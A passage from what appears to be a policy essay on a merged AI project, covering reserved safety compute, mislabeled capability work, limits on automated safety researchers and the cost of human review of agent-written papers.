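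This could make safety easier to protect by law. Congress could reserve a fixed share of a project's compute for safety and send auditors to check, but it can't order talented people to apply for jobs. A merger would then give safety researchers more chips immediately. A one-tenth share of the five labs' compute at the end of 2025 would have been about 613,000 H100-equivalents, a third of OpenAI's total compute. Managers could still cheat by labeling capability work as safety work, since training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to prepare a plan for using automated researchers on safety, with limits on their authority that the project's board would have to approve.

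Access to the newest models would also become more important, because the safety team would need the models to conduct research as well as be its subjects. An approval rule should therefore let the safety team use each new model in a closed environment while the capability team waits.

Compute would hardly limit experiments as small as those in Anthropic's study. One percent of the five labs' chips could do nearly three million half-hour training runs a day, though running the agents and testing the results would take additional compute. Designing good tests and checking the agents' work would be harder. The agents wrote a short paper on each method so that people could review it. A reviewer who spent an hour on each of the 1,601 papers would need 40 working weeks, so a project with thousands of agents would again have to wait to hire people and get them security clearances.
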